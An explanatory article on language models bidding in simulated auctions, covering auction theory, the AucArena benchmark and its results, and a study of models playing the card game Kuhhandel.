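# Language-model agents as bidders in simulated auctions

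## What is a simulated auction benchmark, and how should a bidder play?

A simulated auction benchmark is a test in which an ordinary computer program runs an auction and language models (systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4 that respond to text with text) place the bids. The goods and money are imaginary. Auctions suit this because one small task requires several skills: pricing an item, guessing what others will pay, and budgeting when several things are for sale. They are also easy to score. Every bidder ends with a profit or a loss, and economists worked out the best bid for simple auctions decades ago, so researchers can compare a model's bid with a known answer.

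In *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built AucArena, where models compete for a series of items on a fixed budget. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran one-item auctions modelled on economists' experiments with paid volunteers, to find out which human bidding habits the models share.

### The simulation loop

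In the simplest auctions of Shah and colleagues, a program first draws a value for each of three bidders, with every amount from $0 to $49 equally likely. This value sets what the prize is worth to the bidder, since a language model has no use for the prize itself. The program then credits the winner with that value minus the price. Economists call this method induced value and also use it with people.

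The program then writes a prompt for each bidder with the rules, the bidder's own value and an objective, in this case to "place a bid that maximizes your expected profit". It queries the model separately for each bidder, so no bidder sees another's value or reasoning. The reply has two labelled fields, a plan of up to 100 words and an action, and the program reads the bid only from the action field. It awards the item to the highest bidder, breaking ties at random, then calculates the payment and records each bidder's profit, which is zero for the losers. It then draws new values and starts the next auction. In the main experiments, bidders receive no information about earlier auctions.

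Each run records an instruction, a written plan and a bid, which are separate pieces of evidence. An agent may write a cautious plan and then bid recklessly, and the reckless bid may follow from a prompt that asked the agent to win at any price.

AucArena's loop is longer. The auctioneer, a program with fixed rules and no language model, presents ten items one after another. On each item, the bidders raise the price or withdraw, round after round, until nobody goes higher. The models write a plan before the first item. After each sale, they update a record of their remaining budget and everyone's profits and purchases, then revise the plan. The auctioneer corrects mistakes in that record so that an early arithmetic error doesn't affect bidding on later items.

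### Three formats and the best bid in each

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the standard auction formats in *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), its background paper to that year's economics prize. In a first-price auction, everyone submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. A second-price auction works the same way, except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. In an ascending auction, the price rises publicly until one bidder remains.

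How to bid depends on what the bidders know. The easiest case to analyse is private values, in which each bidder knows what the item is worth to them and would learn nothing more about that from other people's opinions. An example is a painting bought for the pleasure of looking at it.

In a second-price auction with private values, a bidder should bid exactly what the item is worth to it, a result the economist William Vickrey published in 1961. A bidder that values the item at $60 should bid $60, because its bid determines whether it wins, while the highest rival bid determines the price.

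- Suppose it bids $70 instead. This changes the outcome only when the best rival bid lies between $60 and $70. If that bid is $65, the bidder now wins, pays $65 and loses $5.
- Suppose it bids $50. This changes the outcome only when the best rival bid lies between $50 and $60. If that bid is $55, the bidder misses a profit of $5.

In every other case the change makes no difference. Brown University's *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) proves the general result in the same way. If v is the bidder's value and p is the highest rival bid, any winning bid earns v − p and any losing bid earns zero. A bid of v wins when v − p is positive and loses when it is negative, so no other bid can do better, whatever the rivals bid. Krishna (2009), in *Auction Theory*, calls bidding v "weakly dominant", meaning that other bids sometimes do equally well but never do better.

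The same reasoning covers the ascending auction, where the best policy is to stay in until the price reaches one's value and then leave. Shah and colleagues use a clock version, in which the price starts at zero and rises by 50 cents a tick, and every model chooses at each tick whether to stay or exit. The last model remaining pays the price at which its last rival left. A bidder with a value of $60 whose strongest rival has a value of $45 thus wins at about $45, as it would in a second-price auction. AucArena's open auction lets a bidder jump from $1,200 to $2,000 in a single bid, so the winner can pay more than it would have in a clock auction.

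First-price auctions are harder because the bidder pays what it bids. Bidding $60 for something worth $60 earns nothing even on a win. A lower bid earns more per win but wins less often, and the best bid balances the two. How often it wins depends on the rivals, so economists look for an equilibrium, a set of bidding rules in which each bidder's rule is best when all the others bid as theory prescribes. For n bidders whose private values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, and who care only about average profit, the equilibrium bid is

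b = ((n − 1)/n) · v

With three bidders and a value of $60, that is two-thirds of $60, or $40.

To check that $40 is the right bid, suppose values run from $0 to $100 and both rivals bid two-thirds of their values. A bid of $40 beats a rival whose value is below $60, which happens 60% of the time, so it beats both rivals 36% of the time. The profit on a win is $20, so the average profit is 0.36 × $20, or $7.20. The same calculation gives about $6.08 for a bid of $30 and $5.63 for a bid of $50. With more rivals, a bidder should bid closer to its value. The right bid for the same $60 item is $30 against one rival and $54 against nine.

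This formula, used as a benchmark for language models, gives the best bid only if the rivals behave roughly as the theory assumes. Against two rivals that never bid above $30, a bid of $31 wins every time and earns $29, which is $9 more than the equilibrium bid of $40 would earn. The formula also assumes that the bidder wants to maximize its own profit, so it may not give the best bid for one that mainly wants to beat or hurt the others.

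When bidders play correctly under these assumptions, the seller expects the same income from either sealed format, a result economists call revenue equivalence. In the second-price version of this three-bidder auction, a winner with a value of $60 pays the higher of the two rival values, which averages $40 given that both are below $60. Human volunteers in laboratories deviate from correct play, mostly by bidding too high.

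### The winner's curse

Many things for sale have a common value, which is the same for every bidder but unknown to all of them. The Academy's example is the right to drill for oil in an unexplored area. Each company pays for its own geological tests and gets a somewhat different estimate, but the amount of oil is the same whichever company wins.

Suppose an item is worth $25 to whoever gets it. Three bidders each receive an estimate of that value with a random error, equally likely to be anything from $20 too low to $20 too high. Bidding the estimate is risky even though each estimate is right on average, because the bidder with the highest estimate wins. The highest of three such errors averages +$10, while the middle one averages zero and the lowest −$10.

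If all three bidders bid their estimates in a first-price auction, the winner pays $35 on average for something worth $25 and loses $10. Under second-price rules, the winner pays the middle estimate, which averages $25, and roughly breaks even. If the estimates in a single auction are $37, $24 and $14, for example, the first-price winner loses $12 and the second-price winner gains $1.

This is the winner's curse. Shah and colleagues give a formula for its size. With n bidders and errors of up to ε in either direction, the winner should expect the item to be worth ((n − 1)/(n + 1)) · ε less than its estimate. If ε = $20, the correction is $10 for three bidders and $15 for seven. With seven bidders, even the second-highest estimate is $10 too high on average, so the second-price rule no longer protects a bidder that bids its own estimate without correcting it.

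A sensible bidder corrects for this in advance by estimating what the item is likely to be worth *if this bid wins*. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), Robert Wilson, one of the two winners of the 2020 prize, showed that fear of the curse leads rational bidders to bid below their own best estimate. Under first-price rules they have to bid lower still, because bidders who bid their corrected estimate only break even. For most estimates, the equilibrium formula that Shah and colleagues take from the laboratory literature amounts to subtracting the whole $20. A bidder with an estimate of $35 would bid about $15. Of the $20 cut, $10 offsets the inflated estimate and the other $10 is the bidder's expected profit.

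The benchmarks differ from this textbook case in ways that affect how to read their results. Shah and colleagues draw the common value from between $20 and $29, with errors of up to $20, and state the range in the prompt. A bidder can therefore rule out every bid above $29, however high its estimate, so a bid of $35 shows a failure to use plain information as well as a failure to reason about winning. AucArena by default gives every bidder an estimate 10% above the true value, which tests whether a bidder leaves a margin for error. This is a simpler skill than correcting for the winner's curse, which Chen and colleagues present the setup as reproducing. In the winner's curse, the loss comes from the most optimistic bidder winning, but here all the bidders are equally optimistic.

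### Four things called "overbidding"

Papers on auctions use "overbidding" for at least four different errors, and a model can make any one of them without making the others. The term is best reserved for bids above the bidder's value.

| Fault | The bid is higher than ... | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overbidding | what the item is worth to the bidder | Item worth $60, second-price auction. The bidder offers $70, the best rival $65. It wins and loses $5. |
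| Bidding above equilibrium | what theory prescribes for the format | Item worth $60, first-price auction, three bidders. The bidder offers $50 where theory prescribes $40. A win still earns $10. |
| Bidding beyond one's funds | the money the bidder holds | Item worth $4,000. A bidder with $3,000 left offers $3,500. The program rejects the bid. |
| Overpaying | what it took to beat the other bidders | Item worth $2,000. The rivals offer $1,200 and $1,100, the bidder $2,000. It wins and earns nothing. |

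The $50 bid in the table can never lose money. It is a mistake only because $40 earns more on average against rivals who follow the theory. Studies may use "overbidding" for bids like this one or for bids above the item's value, but only bids above value risk a loss. When the item has a common value, a bidder can shade its bid and still overbid. For example, a bidder who estimates the value at $35 and offers $30 has bid too much if the item is worth $25.

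A bidder that offers more money than it has left has failed to track its budget, but it may still have judged the price well. The rejected offer of $3,500 was a sound price, $500 below the item's value. Chen and colleagues count such offers as failed bids, along with offers too low to beat the standing bid, so a model's rate of failed bids doesn't measure how well it judges prices.

Overpaying is the hardest of the four to establish, because it depends on what the rivals would have done. The case in the table comes from an example log in Chen and colleagues' paper. An item with a starting price of $1,000 drew opening bids of $1,200, $1,100 and $2,000, and the two lower bidders withdrew at once. They might have kept bidding against an opening bid of $1,300, but the next item in the log, also worth $2,000, sold for $1,200, which suggests that the $2,000 bid was several hundred dollars too high.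 In a sealed first-price auction, nobody can avoid some overpaying. A bidder who correctly offers $40 and then learns that the next bid was $25 has paid $15 more than it needed to without making a mistake.

### Spreading a budget over several items

All the rules so far treat an auction as a single event. Once a bidder has to buy several items out of one purse, a price below value is no longer enough to make a purchase good. Chen and colleagues write the problem as follows. Bidder i chooses its bids so as to maximize

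U = Σ (vⱼ − pⱼ) · xⱼ, subject to Σ pⱼ · xⱼ ≤ B

where vⱼ is the value of item j, pⱼ the price it sells for, xⱼ is 1 if the bidder wins the item and 0 if not, and B is the budget. The first sum is total profit, and the condition keeps total spending within the budget.

A bidder might have $6,000 left and two items to come. The first is worth $4,000 and is going for $3,000. The second is worth $10,000, has a starting price of $5,000 and will sell for $6,000. Buying the first item brings a profit of $1,000 but leaves $3,000, too little even for an opening bid on the second. Skipping the first and buying the second brings a profit of $4,000. Buying the first item therefore leaves the bidder $3,000 worse off, though it involves none of the four faults above. Economists call the profit that money could have earned in its best other use its opportunity cost.

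As a rough way to account for this cost, a bidder should pay at most v/(1 + λ) for an item worth v, where λ is the profit that each dollar held back will earn later. If λ is 0.5, the limit for an item worth $3,000 is $2,000, because buying at that price makes $1,000, the same profit the $2,000 would have made elsewhere. A bidder short of money should apply this discount even under second-price rules, where bidding full value would otherwise be best. When money is plentiful, λ falls to zero and the discount disappears. Hoarding is also a mistake, because the formula for U does not count unspent cash.

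The bidder isn't told λ and has to estimate it, which is difficult because λ depends on what the remaining items will sell for, and so on how much the rivals want them and how much money the rivals have left. A bidder may even try to drain a rival's budget by pushing up the price the rival pays now. In AucArena, the ten standard items have starting prices that add up to $30,000 and true values twice as high, so a bidder with the smaller of the two budgets, $20,000, could not afford everything even if nobody bid against it. The prompts make the trade-off explicit by requiring each model to give every remaining item a priority from 1 to 3, where 1 marks an item to give up if that saves money for the rest of the auction and 3 marks a top priority. Researchers can then compare these stated priorities with the bids that follow.

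### Scoring a bidder against its rivals

In a single auction with a known equilibrium, a researcher can measure how far each bid is from the equilibrium bid. There is no simple formula for that bid when bidders with budgets compete openly for ten items. Raw profit is an unreliable substitute, because the same bidder will earn more against timid rivals than against aggressive ones. Chen and colleagues therefore rank their bidders mainly by TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft Research developed to match players on Xbox Live.

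TrueSkill keeps two numbers for each player, an estimate of skill (μ) and the uncertainty in that estimate (σ). After each game it raises the estimate for players who finished ahead and lowers it for those who finished behind. An upset changes the ratings more than an expected result does, and the uncertainty tends to shrink as a player plays more games. Chen and colleagues chose TrueSkill because it accounts for this uncertainty, which matters when each experiment has ten runs.

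TrueSkill uses only the final standings of a game, as Jeong (2017) points out in *Trueskill*, a set of seminar slides on the method. Profits of $9,000, $50 and $0 therefore produce the same update as profits of $51, $50 and $0. A bidder that loses $100 while its two rivals lose $500 and $900 finishes first, and its rating goes up. TrueSkill thus measures relative profit, while the equilibrium bids worked out above maximize absolute profit.

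## How does AucArena test language models, and what did it find?

Chen and colleagues released AucArena in October 2023 and last revised their paper in August 2024. They presented the work as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. Workshops there usually review papers more lightly than the main programme does. *PLANET* (2025), a survey of planning tests for language models, lists AucArena as a test of strategic planning. In *Shachi*, Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it as one of ten tasks in their simulation framework.

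The models tested in AucArena are now old. The paper's 2023 version tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM-2, and Anthropic's Claude-Instant-1.2 and Claude 2. The 2024 revision dropped PaLM-2 and the Claude models and reported on seven models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo from OpenAI, Gemini 1.0 Pro from Google, LLaMA-2-13b from Meta, and Mistral-7b and Mixtral-8x7b from Mistral. All seven belong to model lines that first came out in 2023. LLaMA-2-13b and Mistral-7b, with 13 and 7 billion parameters, were small even then. None of the seven is a reasoning model, which uses extra computation to work through a problem before answering.

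### One item from start to finish

Chen and colleagues based their bidder on the belief-desire-intention model from philosophy, which explains an agent's actions by what it believes, wants and plans. In AucArena, the belief is a record of the current state of the auction, the desire is the objective in the prompt, and the intention is a written plan. The bidder works in four steps, each with its own prompt.

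Chen and colleagues made up the names and descriptions of all the items so that nothing a model had learned about real goods would affect its bids. For example, an item called Implement G has a starting price of $2,000 and a resale value of $4,000. The bidders don't know the resale value, but each sees an estimate of $4,400.

- **Planning.** Before the first sale, the model receives its budget and the list of everything on offer. It writes a strategy and gives each item a priority from 1 (lowest) to 3 (highest).
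- **Bidding.** The auctioneer announces the item. The model has its plan and the bids so far in front of it, and it must give reasons before it bids or withdraws. In one logged case a rival had offered $2,300 and the next bid had to be at least $200 higher. GPT-4 wrote that this still left a margin of $2,100, added that it should be ready to step back if the price climbed too far, and bid $2,500.
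- **Belief update.** After the sale, the model summarizes how everyone behaved and brings its record of the auction up to date. If GPT-4 had won Implement G at $2,500 as its first purchase, it should have recorded $17,500 left out of $20,000.
- **Replanning.** The model reads the record and the list of remaining items, and changes its priorities if it sees a reason to.

A win at $2,500 would have looked like a profit of $1,900 to GPT-4 and would really have been worth $1,500.

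The prompts also contain some advice. They repeat the objective at several steps, as the highest profit "compared to all other bidders", and tell the model to win items as cheaply as it can. The bidding prompt lists "common practices", including opening at or slightly above the starting price and then raising gradually. Chen and colleagues write that they tried to leave out concrete strategies, but this comes close to one. They also say they lacked the resources to test other wordings rigorously, so their results don't show how much of the bidding depends on this advice.

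The main experiments ran each auction ten times with three bidders. Chen and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how random their word choices are, to zero. This makes results easier to reproduce, but ten runs with the same models and item order may be near-copies and carry less information than ten independent trials.

### What the prices and budgets imply

The ten items include two at each starting price: $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000. Every item is worth twice its starting price, but every bidder overestimates that value by 10%. An item that starts at $1,000 is therefore worth $2,000, but bidders estimate its value at $2,200. A winning bid between those two amounts seems profitable but loses money. For an item that starts at $5,000, this range is $10,000 to $11,000.

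The model is told in its prompt that its estimate may be too high or too low, but not which or by how much. A bidder that stops at 90% of its estimate still can't lose money on any item. It also has plenty of room to profit, since a single bidder that bought all ten items at their starting prices would pay $30,000 for goods worth $60,000.

The budget determines how much of this profit competition can remove. With $20,000 each, three bidders hold $60,000 between them, exactly what the goods are worth, so the group can't make a loss if all ten items sell. One bidder can still pay too much for an item, but then the group has less to spend on the others, and at least one of them sells for less than it is worth. With $40,000 each, the group holds $120,000 and can make a loss. A single bidder could then buy everything at starting prices and have $10,000 left over, so budgeting hardly matters and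 the main skill is knowing when to stop. Chen and colleagues also ran auctions with $10,000 each, where the bidders' combined money only just covers the starting prices. They call the $10,000, $20,000 and $40,000 budgets insufficient, sufficient and abundant.

### Bookkeeping

Before comparing profits, Chen and colleagues checked whether the models could follow the rules and keep accurate records. They counted failed bids, which the auctioneer has to reject, and belief errors, which are wrong entries in the record of budgets, profits and purchases. On *Auction Arena*, their project page for the 2023 version, they report that better models made fewer belief errors.

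However, a model can have a low rate of failed bids without bidding well. LLaMA-2-13b made no failed bids because it withdrew from every item, so it also never earned anything. Under a rating based on finishing order, it would still rank above any bidder that ended the auction with a loss.

The profit results don't show the full effect of bookkeeping errors, because AucArena's auctioneer corrects a model's wrong beliefs about budgets before the next item. Without the correction, a bidder that had $7,500 left but wrote down $17,500 might spend the next few items offering money it doesn't have. If it wrote down $750 instead, it would sit out the rest of the auction with most of its money unspent. The correction prevents both outcomes, which lets researchers study pricing and planning separately from arithmetic. But a model working alone could earn less than these results show, and the gap would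 be largest for the weaker models, which make more of these errors.

### Who won

GPT-4 finished ahead of most of the other models. A simple program with fixed bidding rules also beat most of the language models in most settings. The paper's abstract mildly describes this as "occasional outperformance by simpler methods". According to *Auction Arena*, the rule-based bidder did especially well in the 2023 version when budgets were large.

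This result makes sense because, when money is plentiful and every item is worth twice its starting price, there is little room to improve on a program that bids up to a sensible limit. A language model can also make several kinds of mistakes that such a program can't, such as passing up a good purchase because of faulty reasoning. The result is weak evidence about auctions in which values are harder to judge, because a fixed rule would have less information to use.

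GPT-4 bid better than the other 2023 models, but this didn't show that planning in words was a good way to bid. The rule-based bidder, which was much cheaper to run, often did as well as GPT-4 or better.

### How the models bid

Chen and colleagues measured the aggressiveness of each new bid as the percentage by which it exceeded the previous highest bid. After the opening bid on an item, the smallest normal raise was about 10%. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo mostly stayed near this minimum, while Mistral-7b and GPT-3.5-Turbo made many raises of 11% or more.

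Chen and colleagues describe the small raises as conservative and rational. Raising by the minimum does keep a bidder from paying much more than it needs to beat its rivals. But the prompt also recommends small raises, so GPT-4 may just have followed instructions better than Mistral-7b did. Small raises also don't prevent a bidder from paying more than an item is worth. A bidder that doesn't stop in time can climb from $1,000 to $2,400 in small steps and lose $400 on an item worth $2,000.

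In the auctions with $40,000 budgets and the most expensive items first, bidders competed intensely for the opening items, and Mistral-7b won some of them at a loss, which is overbidding in the strict sense. Chen and colleagues call this the winner's curse, but the winner's curse can't arise when all the bidders have the same estimate. Either Mistral-7b lacked caution and bid right up to its estimate, which could lose it at most $1,000 on a $5,000 item, or it failed to use the estimate in its prompt and bid above it. The reported losses don't show which happened.

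GPT-3.5-Turbo made the opposite mistake and often withdrew with plenty of money left. In one logged case, it refused to open the bidding on Implement G at $2,000, although its estimate was $4,400, and explained that it wanted to save its money for high-value items. In another, it withdrew from the bidding on a high-value item, Equipment E, which had a starting price of $5,000 and an estimated value of $11,000. It called its $15,000 budget "not sufficient to make a competitive bid", although the budget exceeded the estimated value by $4,000.

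Each explanation seems prudent without the figures. The second contains a comparison error that no correction by the auctioneer could fix, because the model already had the right budget and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

GPT-3.5-Turbo also bid about equally often on every item, regardless of the item's value or the model's budget. It typically made a few bids and then dropped out. With $10,000 budgets, this worked well on the $4,000 items because few rivals had money left to compete for them. With $40,000 budgets, rivals could always keep bidding, and GPT-3.5-Turbo earned nothing on most items.

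### Planning for later items

Researchers can use the priority scores to follow a bidder's plan during an auction. When the items came in ascending order of price, GPT-4 saved its money for the valuable items at the end, while the other models spent faster. Saving early makes sense given the opportunity cost. At starting prices, the last two items offer a profit of $5,000 each and the first two only $1,000 each, so a dollar spent early may mean losing several dollars of profit later.

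The 2023 version shows the adjustment in more detail. It used eight cheap items and two expensive ones, and varied when the expensive ones were auctioned. In one arrangement they came fifth and sixth, and each bidder had $20,000. At first, GPT-4 gave both expensive items an average priority of 3.0 and each cheap item about 1.6. Once both expensive items were gone, its average for the remaining cheap items rose to 2.4, and it rated the last one 2.9. This adjustment is sound because a cheap item is worth skipping only while there is something better to save for, and unspent money earns nothing at the end of the auction.

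PaLM-2 planned badly in the same arrangement, giving the expensive items average priorities of 2.2 and 2.0 at the start, below the 2.6 or 2.7 it gave every cheap one. Chen and colleagues tracked each model's remaining money after each sale and found that PaLM-2 also spent quickly before the profitable items came up. In the 2024 version, Mistral-7b and Gemini 1.0 Pro made the cruder mistake of assigning priorities to items that had already been auctioned.

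Saving money is less clearly the right strategy when the most expensive items come first. In that case, most models gave those items top priority, which Chen and colleagues call greedy. GPT-4 stayed out of the earliest bidding and saved its budget for the next three or four items. Waiting can help if rivals use up their budgets on the first items, but the bidder may also miss the best purchases, since later items are worth less.

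### Did the bids follow the plans?

To test whether a model acted on its own priorities, Chen and colleagues compared the priority it gave each item with the number of bids it made on that item and with whether it won. They used Spearman's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. They calculated it for the plan the model wrote before the auction and for its latest plan just before each item came up.

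| Model | First plan and bids | First plan and wins | Latest plan and bids | Latest plan and wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

LLaMA-2-13b is missing because it never bid.

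Chen and colleagues conclude that current plans match actions better than initial plans do. This is clearly true of the two GPT-4 models, but the improvement is mostly small for Mixtral-8x7b and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the match between priorities and bids got slightly worse for GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mistral-7b. GPT-3.5-Turbo's written priorities had almost no relation to what it won.

Even GPT-4's figures need careful interpretation. The number of bids is a rough measure of commitment, since a bidder may win a high-priority item with a single bid if nobody else competes. Winning also depends on the rivals. Expensive items tend to attract both high priorities and long bidding wars, which would produce some correlation between priority and number of bids even if the model never used its plan.

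Chen and colleagues tested the value of planning more directly by running auctions between three copies of the same model. One planned and replanned as usual, one wrote a plan at the start and never changed it, and one had no plan. The copy that replanned did best. The copy with the fixed plan sometimes did worse than the one without a plan, particularly with $40,000 budgets.

The budget traces from 2023 suggest why a fixed plan can hurt. If the expensive items come early, the bidder has marked all the later ones as low priority and has no chance to revise the plan. It keeps passing up cheap items to save money for expensive ones that have already been sold.

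In the 2023 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues found that bidders without a plan were too conservative. In the 2024 version, they attributed these bidders' good results with a $40,000 budget to greedy bidding, which large budgets allow. The models and items changed between versions, so both descriptions may be accurate. If so, the value of planning depends on how a model bids by default. A plan can help a timid bidder choose items to buy, or keep a reckless one from bidding on items it should skip.

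### The comparison with people

For the 2024 version, Chen and colleagues paid four graduate students to play. Each auction offered the usual ten items to one human, one GPT-4-Turbo agent and one GPT-3.5-Turbo agent, each with $20,000. The table gives average profits, with the average number of items won in brackets.

| Bidder | Random order | Cheapest items first | Most expensive items first |
|---|---|---|---|
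| Human | $7,237.50 (3.8) | $10,862.50 (3.8) | $10,025.00 (5.0) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | $8,712.50 (5.0) | $7,525.00 (5.0) | $8,287.50 (4.3) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | $3,325.00 (1.0) | $2,875.00 (1.3) | $950.00 (0.5) |

The students did best when the order of the items followed a pattern. With the cheapest items first, they waited for the valuable ones, winning fewer items than GPT-4-Turbo but earning about $2,900 on each, against about $1,500 for the model. With the most expensive items first, they bid aggressively from the start, while GPT-4-Turbo bid less aggressively and earned less. Its caution apparently reduced its profit, which suggests that saving money is not good planning for every item order.

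In random order, GPT-4-Turbo came out ahead by $1,475 per auction. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that people find it harder to plan when values are unpredictable, while the model stays consistent. The evidence for this is thin. The averages look as if each student played once in each order, which would make the whole difference $5,900 over four auctions, slightly less than the $6,000 profit from buying two more $5,000 items at $7,000 each. The order was also more predictable than "random" suggests, at least for the models, because their prompts list all the items at the start.

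GPT-3.5-Turbo won about one item per auction or fewer, but it paid low prices when it did win. When items were sold in random order, it earned more per item than either of the other bidders, but it ended with most of its $20,000 unspent. So its pricing was fine, but it bought too little.

The three bidders put little pressure on one another, since only two competed seriously and the third usually dropped out. When the cheapest items came first, practically everything sold, and the bidders together earned about $21,300 of the $30,000 available. The average price was therefore only about 1.3 times the starting price, far below the point at which an item stops being profitable. These auctions tested how well the bidders chose what to buy, but barely tested whether they could avoid overbidding. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4-Turbo bid reasonably but did not try to drain its opponents' budgets.

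The AucArena paper attributes the students' success partly to better estimates of what the items were worth in the long run. An item's true value in AucArena is always twice its starting price, which is easy to notice for anyone who looks for a pattern. The sample auction log prints the true value next to the sale price, so a bidder who sees such a log can stop relying on the inflated estimate after a sale or two.

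The 2023 version tested whether bidders learn from experience. People and models played ten auctions, and the models could read the log of each auction and update a list of lessons for the next one. No model except GPT-4 improved significantly. The human players' notes included numerical rules. One player treated 1.5 times the starting price as the limit for a good deal, and another planned to keep at least $8,000 until the second-to-last expensive item.

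GPT-4's list has 18 entries, nearly all of which would apply to any auction. They include being patient, setting a fixed maximum bid and avoiding "auction fever", but the list leaves out the fact that the items are worth twice their starting price. GPT-3.5's first lesson was that a reserve price can discourage low opening bids. That may be good advice for a seller, but a bidder can't set a reserve price and would be worse off if there were one.

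## How do language models manage a budget over a long game?

AucArena's bidders could read the whole list of items in advance, and a program corrected their accounts after every sale. In a longer game, items may come up for sale in an unknown order, players may earn money as well as spend it, and an item may be worth nothing until its owner has collected three more like it.

A player can mismanage its budget in four ways. It can lose track of its money, offering coins it doesn't have or planning around coins it has already spent. It can misjudge how much a purchase will add to its final result. It can buy at the wrong time, when the same purchase would have been worthwhile earlier or later. It can also be too cautious and keep money it should have spent. Any of these mistakes can lead to a low final score, so researchers have to look at individual bids to tell which ones a player made.

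### The rules of Cattle Trade

In *Cattle Trade*, Müller and Müller (May 2026) had language models play Kuhhandel, a card game about collecting farm animals. The study covers 242 games of 50 to 60 turns each.

The deck has 40 cards, four for each of ten animals. A player scores only for complete sets of four. The sets range in value from 10 points for chickens to 1,000 for horses, and the final score is

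S = (sum of the values of the completed sets) × (number of completed sets)

The two most valuable sets (horses and cows) score (1,000 + 800) × 2 = 3,600. Three mid-value sets (goats, donkeys and pigs) score (350 + 500 + 650) × 3 = 4,500. A player who already holds k sets with a total value of V gains V + (k + 1)·v by completing another set of value v. A set of chickens, with a printed value of 10, would therefore add 1,540 points for a player who holds the goats, donkeys and pigs.

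On its turn, a player either auctions the top card of the deck or challenges another player to a trade. In an auction, all the other players bid or pass at the same time, and the highest bid stands. Bidding repeats until every bidder passes in the same round. If the best bid is 60 coins, the auctioneer can sell the card for 60 or use its right to buy, which means paying the bidder 60 and keeping the card. This right makes a very low bid risky, because the auctioneer can keep the card for that small amount.

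Players get no change, so one who holds only a 100 card and a 50 card has to pay 100 for an animal that sold for 60. The money goes to the auctioneer, who is a rival, whereas in AucArena it left the game. Each of the four donkey cards brings every player new money, 50 coins for the first and then 100, 200 and 500.

In a trade challenge, one player makes a face-down offer of money cards for an animal that both players own. The other player can accept without looking or make a counter-offer. After a counter-offer, the players swap offers, and whoever offered more takes the contested animal cards. Since some money cards are worth zero, an offer can look larger than it is.

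Coins are worth nothing at the end of the game, so cards, unlike the items in AucArena, have no fixed coin value by which to judge whether a bid is too high. The right price for a card depends entirely on what else the coins could buy and on the chance of getting the rest of the set.

### Models against simple programs

Müller and Müller tested seven inexpensive models, all at low reasoning effort. Six played 47 to 50 games each in the main comparison, while the seventh, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played only 14. Müller and Müller also wrote three rule-based bidders. TrackerAgent counts the cards that have appeared, SetRaceAgent buys aggressively to complete sets, and EconomyAgent spends conservatively.

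Gemini 3 Flash was the best player, with a winning record against every other model and all three programs. The program TrackerAgent came second, with a TrueSkill rating of 28.7, ahead of the other six models. In a further comparison, one model at a time played against different line-ups of the programs. Six of the models played 28 games each. GPT-5.4 Nano won 14.3% of its games, DeepSeek v3.2 10.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 7.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite none. All four had lower average scores than every program. The programs' ratings were 30.8 for TrackerAgent and 29.7 for SetRaceAgent, while EconomyAgent, the most careful spender of the three, had the lowest rating at 26.4.

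Luck matters a lot in this game. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 6,232 points, but its scores ran from zero to over 10,000, partly because the scoring formula multiplies the effect of each extra set. Two or three wins out of 28 are too few to rank the weaker models against one another, but they show that these models played worse than a few fixed rules.

The table covers 98 games. "Average bid" divides the bid for a single card by the value of the complete set, so 1 means the player typically bid as many coins for one card as the whole set is worth in points.

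| Player | Points per coin spent | Average bid | Bids with no competing bid | Auctions with a bid beyond funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.77 | 0.91 | 21.7% | 0.00% |
| TrackerAgent (program) | 1.55 | 1.14 | 58.7% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.46 | 0.36 | 6.8% | 0.35% |
| SetRaceAgent (program) | 1.46 | 0.83 | 67.0% | 0.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 4.8% | 0.43% |
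| EconomyAgent (program) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 59.6% | 0.00% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.74 | 1.44 | 74.6% | 0.47% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.70 | 1.03 | 75.4% | 0.49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 9.1% | 0.87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.23 | 2.52 | 78.5% | 1.20% |

### Losing track of money

Kuhhandel penalizes players for bidding more money than they have, which Müller and Müller call overbidding. A winner that can't pay must show everyone its money, and the auction starts again. A player that overbids a second time is out of that auction. The programs and Gemini 3 Flash never overbid, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did so in about one auction in 83.

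Poor memory can't be the main cause of overbidding, because the bidding prompt gives the player's current total and lists its money cards. A model that bids 200 with 170 coins has failed to use a number in its prompt. Some of these bids may also have been deliberate. The prompt allows players to bid more than they can pay, and a player that expects a rival to go higher might risk an overbid to push up the price.

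Even at 1.20%, the error is too rare to explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite finished last. The amounts it paid in valid bids did far more damage. The model also failed to account for its funds when trading. It repeatedly started trade challenges after spending its money, and in one game it tried to win a goose with an offer worth nothing, which the other player could beat with 10 coins.

Müller and Müller did not tell the models to check their money before bidding. They note that the programs avoided the error without that advice, but acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. A program receives its balance as a number and does exact arithmetic, while a language model has to find the balance in a page of text. A developer could prevent this error by having ordinary software reject any bid above the balance, as AucArena's auctioneer does.

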